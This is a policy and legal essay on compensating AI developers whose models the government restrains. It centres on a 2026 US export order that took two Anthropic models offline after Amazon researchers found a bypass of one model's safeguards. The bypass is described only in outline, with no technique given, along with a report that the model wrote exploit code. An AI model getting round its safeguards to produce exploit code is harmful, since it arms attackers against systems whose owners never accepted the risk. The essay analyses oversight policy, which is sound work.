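When the US Department of Agriculture destroys animals to stop a disease, it generally compensates farmers for the animals' market value but not for the income they lose while their barns are empty. One reason is that a farmer who expected nothing might hide the first sick animal. The same reasoning could support compensating AI developers that promptly report a failed safety test, but it might also encourage companies to build dangerous models. The department deals with the equivalent problem in farming by refusing to pay owners who broke disease rules. Since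 the end of 2024, it has also required poultry farms that previously had bird flu to pass a biosecurity audit before they can qualify for compensation again.

Owners of other property have often received nothing. Virginia ordered the destruction of ornamental cedar trees because they carried a fungus that ruined nearby apple orchards. In *Miller v. Schoene* (1928), the Supreme Court let the state do this without paying the owners, though they were no more to blame than a farmer with sick cattle.

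The Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay when it takes private property for public use, and a regulation can count as a taking if it goes too far. Courts usually consider how much the owner loses, what the owner could reasonably expect when investing, and the character of the government's action. In *Lucas v. South Carolina Coastal Council* (1992), the Supreme Court held that a rule depriving land of all economic value is a taking, unless existing property or nuisance law already prohibited the use. That exception closely resembles Nozick's. The Court added that owners of goods for sale, unlike landowners, should expect that a new regulation might make those goods worthless.

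| Restraint | Usual compensation | Who may get nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Quarantine, United States | None as a general right | Most people |
| Quarantine, Germany | Lost earnings | People who could have avoided it by vaccination |
| Culled livestock, United States | Market value of the animals | Owners who broke disease rules |
| Regulatory taking, United States | Value of what the government took | Owners whose use was already unlawful |

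A developer would probably lose a takings claim over a 90-day wait. In *Tahoe-Sierra* (2002), the US Supreme Court held that a 32-month ban on building around Lake Tahoe was not automatically a taking, though it said a ban of more than a year might deserve special scepticism. A suspended model also keeps much of its value if the order ends soon. A developer would have a stronger claim against a permanent ban on a harmless model, but a court might still say that anyone who invests in frontier AI should expect regulation.

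### Does a wealthy company deserve anything?

The case for paying a restrained company nothing is strong when the company is rich and chose a hazardous business in the hope of large profits. Its investors accepted the risk of regulation when they bought their shares. Nobody paid the public for bearing the danger while the model was running. If taxpayers must then pay the company to stop, the public bears both the danger and the expense of ending it, while the company keeps the profits when things go well. Large payments might also deter officials from acting against a dangerous model.

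This argument works well for general rules such as a waiting period, which take little from each company and treat competitors alike. It works less well when officials single out one developer by mistake. If restraint costs the government nothing, officials have little reason to avoid false positives. In the earlier example, a test blocked about 50 safe models to catch 9 dangerous ones. Compensating developers $490 million for each safe model blocked would cost about $24 billion, or $2.7 billion for each dangerous model caught. If taxpayers would refuse to pay that much, they should ask whether it is fair to make the developers pay it.

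A reasonable compromise would be to compensate a developer when officials made a mistake they could have avoided with reasonable care, and to pay nothing for general delays or for orders that the evidence justified at the time. A company that hid test results would get nothing. A careful start-up that officials shut down for good reason might get more under Nozick's principle, so there is a case for helping such firms separately.

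Compensation can be in kind, as Nozick allows. The government could offer a suspended developer free testing and a place at the front of the queue for review. In the example above, being delayed alone costs the developer about $5.5 million a day, so a retest 30 days sooner would be worth more than $160 million.

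## The US order of June 2026 against two Anthropic models

The United States has no AI licensing law, but in June 2026 its Commerce Department used export rules to force two frontier models from one company, Anthropic, out of use for nearly three weeks. Some of the facts are still in dispute.

### The executive order of 2 June

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. It gave the model only to selected organisations, which used it to defend their own systems under a programme called Project Glasswing. When Anthropic wanted to add more organisations, the White House refused and the company complied. Mowshowitz, in *The AI Ad-Hoc Prior Restraint Era Begins*, thought it unclear whether officials had any legal power to enforce the refusal.

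President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on 2 June. Officials had 60 days to create a secret benchmark of AI models' hacking abilities, which the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) would use to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". They also had to design a voluntary framework under which developers could ask whether a model was covered, let the government examine it for up to 30 days before other trusted partners received it, and help officials choose those partners.

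Section 3(c) provides that nothing in the section authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. This limits only what officials may do under section 3. Section 5 preserves the powers that agencies already had under other laws, and Commerce used one of those powers ten days later.

### Nineteen days without Fable

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the two share an underlying model. Fable had strong safeguards and was open to the public, while Mythos had fewer safeguards and went only to a few Glasswing partners. Researchers at Amazon then found a way round some of Fable's safeguards, and Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, passed the finding to officials (Reddie, *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, 2026).

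At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary. It required the company to get a licence before giving any foreign national access to either model, in any country, even if that person worked for Anthropic. The law firm HSF Kramer reports that Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply. The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone.

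On 26 June Lutnick lifted the requirement on Mythos 5 for a list of trusted partners, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign staff, having "determined that appropriate safeguards are in place". Fable stayed unavailable until Commerce lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. Anthropic restored access the next day, 19 days after the letter. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) describes the outcome as a fragile truce.

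### A cyberweapon or a few known flaws

David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, gave the fullest public version of the government's case. Rozenshtein (2026) reports in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that Sacks described the bypass as enabling the "operability of a cyber weapon". In Sacks's account, officials asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw Fable, the company refused, and the government issued the export order reluctantly, as a last resort.

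Anthropic gave a very different account on the day of the order. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) said that the company had received only verbal evidence of a narrow bypass. According to Anthropic, the bypass had exposed a few minor flaws that were already known and that other public models could find without any bypass.

After two weeks of review, Anthropic said that in one case Fable had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw. The first statement did not mention this code. But all eight other models that Anthropic tested could write the same demonstration, including its own much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7.

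The two accounts are partly compatible. An attacker can use working code that exploits a flaw, so Sacks's account had some basis. But if eight other models can produce such code, withdrawing Fable would hardly have slowed an attacker, and American officials could not have withdrawn Kimi at all. Anthropic has an interest in this comparison and chose which models to test, but it named them, so officials who had the Amazon report could repeat the test. Anthropic also reports that researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a testing office inside the Commerce Department, examined Fable's old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong.

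Officials may have feared that a bypass that works for one harmless task might, with more effort, lead to one that unlocks everything Mythos can do, though the report did not show this. Anthropic itself expects somebody to find a bypass of that kind eventually, although nobody had found one for Fable. The fear was reasonable, but it applies to every capable model with safeguards, and Anthropic warned that the same standard would stop nearly all new releases.

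The claim that Anthropic refused to fix the problem is harder to assess. Neither of the company's statements mentions such a request.

### Is using a hosted model an export?

Export controls usually stop goods, software or technical information from reaching foreigners. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which enforces them, can send a single company a private letter, known as an "is informed" letter, requiring it to get a licence for certain exports. The requirement takes effect at once, without the public comment that a new regulation normally needs. BIS has used such letters fairly regularly to control sales of chips and chip-making equipment to China. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* calls the breadth of the Anthropic letter unprecedented.

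The letter cited two legal grounds, which the law firm Mayer Brown sets out in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). A section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. A separate regulation lets BIS require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia.

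Neither provision settles whether a developer exports a model when a foreigner uses it. Someone in Toronto who uses Fable sends a prompt to Anthropic's servers and receives an answer, but the model's weights never leave those servers.

The export rules treat some transfers inside the United States as exports. A company that releases controlled technology or source code to a foreign national in California makes a "deemed export" to that person's home country. A foreign engineer at Anthropic who works directly with the weights would probably be covered. The Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* doubts that a customer would be, because a release has to reveal the technology and a customer never sees the weights, the architecture or the source code. BIS explained in 2016 that merely potential access to technology is not a release.

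Other evidence also suggests that BIS lacks power over remote access. Mayer Brown cites BIS opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software is not an export, and the industry has relied on those opinions. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would give BIS that power. BIS would not need the bill if it already had the power, although legislatures sometimes pass a law only to remove a doubt.

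Commerce could reply that access lets foreign companies copy a model through distillation, in which a rival asks the model an enormous number of questions and trains its own model on the answers. Anthropic itself has accused foreign laboratories of doing this. The Harvard Law Review essay responds by comparing models to ordinary software. Engineers can, with effort, reconstruct source code from the object code that a machine runs, yet the rules exclude object code from deemed exports. If that risk of copying does not turn access into a release, the risk of distillation probably does not either.

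Rozenshtein suggests a better argument for the government. Export law defines technology as information necessary to develop or use a controlled item, so an answer that helps someone build a hacking tool might be controlled even if the model is not. This argument fits the officials' concerns, but the letter named the two models rather than a type of answer, and it did not identify a controlled item that the answers would help to produce. The argument also covers only dangerous answers. To justify blocking every foreign user, including one who wants help with a contract, Commerce would have to show that Fable's safeguards could not prevent those answers.

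The order therefore had a plausible basis as applied to engineers who handle the weights, but a weak one as applied to customers, who made up almost everyone it affected.

### The Legion lawsuit

No judge has decided the question. Legion LegalTech, an American legal technology company with developers in Canada, sued the government on 23 June (Stanciuc, *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown*, 2026). In its complaint, Legion described Fable as "integral to building and operating its platform" (MLex, *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5*, 2026). It asked the court to cancel the order and bar the government from enforcing it, arguing in part that Commerce had gone beyond the export statute.

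Legion also argued that Fable and its answers are "informational materials", which a separate law on economic sanctions protects from government control. But Commerce had not relied on that law. The export rules have a similar exception for software that its owner has already distributed widely, which might have helped Anthropic more.

Legion dropped the case after the models became available again. Spencer Fane, the law firm that represented Legion, quotes one of its lawyers in *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026) as saying the case was about whether an agency could shut off commercial AI "without warning, without evidence, and without process".

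Anthropic never sued over the order. HSF Kramer suggests that other companies consider negotiating rather than suing, since negotiation may bring faster and better results. That is probably good advice for a company losing sales every day. But if every developer follows it, officials can keep using a doubtful power without having to defend it in court.

### GPT-5.6 and the unpublished framework

On 26 June, while Fable was still unavailable, OpenAI announced GPT-5.6. It had planned to offer the model to everyone, but at the government's request it began with a small group of partners whose names it had given to officials. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, described the change as "bad news". The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* cites an 8 July report that the administration had given OpenAI "the green light" for a broad launch.

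OpenAI could apparently have refused the request without breaking any law. But the Commerce Department had just withdrawn a competitor's main product, so OpenAI may have treated the request as a requirement. On 17 July CNBC reported that officials had begun to dictate which organisations could use the newest models, a choice Anthropic and OpenAI had previously made themselves. ChinaTechNews' *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), which reproduces the story, includes a White House official's reply that the government does not approve private companies' releases.

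The administration finished the voluntary framework in early August, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. White House staff went through it with invited companies on 4 August. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reports that only participating companies would see the details.

Some of the framework's contents leaked. Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026) describes a pre-release review of up to 30 days, during which the developer must limit its own employees' access to the model, keep it in a high-security environment and log everyone who uses it. The framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art abilities that pose national security risks, but does not clearly define "state-of-the-art" or "national security risk". Several officials share the review, so no single office is responsible for it.

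The framework excludes open models, whose developers publish the weights, and expressly avoids restricting them after release. If the concern is irreversible danger, this is backwards, because nobody can withdraw published weights, whereas Anthropic could withdraw Fable within hours. Officials may have judged the best open models less dangerous, or wanted to help American open models compete with Chinese ones, but outsiders cannot tell without the text.

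Secrecy also makes the framework less voluntary. In *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI*, Reddy points out that because the benchmark is classified, a developer must approach the government to find out whether its model is covered. Officials also help to choose the partners who get early access, so taking part can bring a commercial advantage. Nobody enforces the framework, but Reddy thinks the June order makes it unlikely that developers will ignore it. Smaller developers complain that the rules are unclear, and Fortune (2026) reports that much of the industry did not know which models they covered or who would count as a trusted partner.

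More than two dozen organisations from the left and the right asked the White House to publish its AI framework (Gold, 2026, *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework*). At the end of September, six companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, signed a separate promise of independent audits and stronger internal controls. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* takes this as a sign that the government will stick to self-regulation. In October, two Democratic senators asked officials how far the industry had influenced the framework (Gold, 2026, *Democrats press White House on still-secret AI framework*). The framework was still unpublished on 13 October, when Conner's (2026) *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* listed what remained unknown, including whether developers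 may share models with other governments.

### Judging the order

The Commerce Department had a legitimate purpose in preventing attacks on computer systems, which harm people who never agreed to the risk. The harm principle therefore allows some restraint even if the developer is blameless. Anthropic says it was careful, and that the US government, a British government institute and several private organisations helped it test Fable's safeguards for thousands of hours in total before the launch. On that account, the best justification for the order is the comparison with quarantine, which also restrains blameless people. If Sacks is right that Anthropic knowingly kept a dangerous product on sale, Ferzan's theory offers a second justification.

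**Evidence.** Officials apparently had one report about one bypass, which could justify a short suspension. Suppose they saw a one-in-five chance that the bypass gave access to Mythos's abilities, and that a safe Fable brought its users $10 million of benefit a day. Under the earlier formula for acting before a hearing, they should have stopped the model if a dangerous Fable would have caused more than $40 million of expected harm a day beyond what attackers could do with other models. An official deciding on a Friday evening could easily have believed the harm would be that large.

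The case for the order should have weakened quickly. Anthropic published its first comparison with other models that same day, and officials could have checked it over the weekend. If the result reduced the chance of real danger to one in 50, the harm needed to justify the order would rise to $490 million a day. Fable nevertheless stayed unavailable for more than two weeks. Officials may have had other evidence they did not reveal, but if so, they should have shown it to a judge in private.

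**Notice.** Anthropic complained that the letter gave no specific details of the security concern. In *Mathews v. Eldridge*, officials at least gave their reasons and invited a reply before they stopped Eldridge's disability payments. Anthropic's customers had no warning, though the company had some if officials did ask it to fix Fable beforehand.

**Equal treatment.** The government reportedly did not plan to impose similar controls on other models with comparable hacking abilities. The table compares what happened to several models.

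| Model | What the government did | Effect on the general public |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | Required a licence three days after launch | No access for 19 days |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Required a licence, with exemptions from 26 June | None, since only selected partners could use it |
| GPT-5.6 | Asked for a limited launch | A wait of about 12 days |
| GPT-5.5 | No reported restriction | None |
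| Open models | Left them out of the framework | None |

Officials could defend treating Fable differently from GPT-5.5. Fable runs on the same underlying model as Mythos, so a complete failure of its safeguards would release much more dangerous abilities. GPT-5.6 is a closer comparison, but in that case the government made a request before the launch instead of giving an order after it. Officials may have learned from the first case. But they gave no public reason for the difference, so neither company could show that they had treated it unfairly.

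The order covered the wrong people. It would have let an American criminal keep using Fable but not a Canadian lawyer. One of its legal grounds concerned military intelligence services in a few countries, yet the licence requirement applied to every foreign national. Rozenshtein notes that controls on the weights could shut out some of the researchers needed to fix the problem. It is also unclear why a way round Fable's safeguards was a reason to restrict Mythos, which had fewer safeguards and was available only to chosen partners.

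Anthropic bears some responsibility for the worldwide shutdown, because the letter did not require it to cut off Americans. Reddie observes that the decision may also have served a political purpose. But Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply, and it had little choice if it could not identify its foreign users. It has since changed its privacy policy to allow it to collect citizenship data, so a similar order might harm Americans less, though everyone would lose some privacy.

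The department that issued the order also decided when to lift it. No independent official examined the evidence, and Legion's lawsuit ended before a court could do so. If judges had treated the models' answers as speech, the *Freedman* safeguards for prior restraint would have required a prompt court decision.

**Path to release.** Rozenshtein calls the letter "standardless", but Anthropic and the government found a solution within 18 days. Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time, CAISI tested it, and Commerce lifted the controls. This is close to what *Foucha* requires, since the restraint ended once the developer had dealt with the reason for it. The filter also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary programming, so the solution still inconveniences Fable's users.

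Anthropic also committed at the same time to give officials earlier access to some future models, set up teams to work on shared government priorities and provide computing power for government research. The company presented these commitments as an extension of work it was already doing, and nobody has shown that Commerce demanded them. But they go well beyond fixing one bypass, and a company whose newest product is off the market is in a poor position to refuse. A written list of conditions would have shown which promises the government had required.

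### Favouritism and the missing statute

Critics suspected that the order had little to do with Fable. In February and March, after a dispute over Anthropic's limits on military use of its models, the administration had labelled the company a supply chain risk, ordered federal agencies to stop using its products and barred defence contractors from doing business with it. When the export order came, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated, writing that "every passing day" proved the Pentagon had been right to expel the company.

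The courts have disagreed about the Pentagon's conduct. In August a federal judge in California found that the supply chain label was "unlawful retaliation", Kelley (2026) reports in *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*. The US District Court for the Northern District of California wrote in its *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) that "the record is slim", referring to the documents the government submitted to justify its actions. In September a divided appeals court in Washington ruled that the Pentagon was justified in excluding Anthropic's models, according to Law360's *DC Circ. Denies Anthropic's Security Risk Suit Against DOD*. Anthropic has asked that court to reconsider.

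Neither decision shows why Commerce issued the export order. Commerce was not the department that had punished Anthropic, and the warning came from Amazon, a major investor in the company. Commerce also withdrew the order in less than three weeks. These facts count against revenge as the main motive. The earlier punishment still matters, because it gives Anthropic good reason to want Commerce to explain the order.

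The second charge is that the administration invented a licensing system without Congress. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, calls the order a "stark contradiction" of the promise in section 3(c). That is legally too strong, because the promise did not limit Commerce's other powers. But the think tank is right about the combined effect, because a company that expects an export order if it refuses a review cannot safely treat the review as voluntary. Its article also imagines officials giving one political party early access to a new model before an election and denying it to the other. There is no evidence that this has happened, but outsiders could not easily find out if it did.

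Even so, the article accepts that the order against Anthropic may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same. A credible company had warned officials about a model that anyone could use, and no American statute covered emergency shutdowns of AI. If the bypass had been as serious as Sacks believed, waiting for Congress would have been reckless. Mayer Brown describes Commerce as using the tools it had, and Just Security says the department may have had no alternative to private, one-off orders unless the government accepted broader safety rules for AI.

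This defence holds for the first few days, but the administration was partly responsible for its own lack of options. It had boasted of removing regulation and had dropped the previous administration's export rule on model weights. It also had other ways to use the same export law. Mayer Brown suggests that BIS could publish a temporary control on every model above a stated level of ability. It would still be unclear whether remote access is an export, but the control would apply equally to Anthropic's competitors and let them know what to expect. No gap in the law prevented Lutnick from telling Anthropic in writing what the danger was and which test Fable had to pass.
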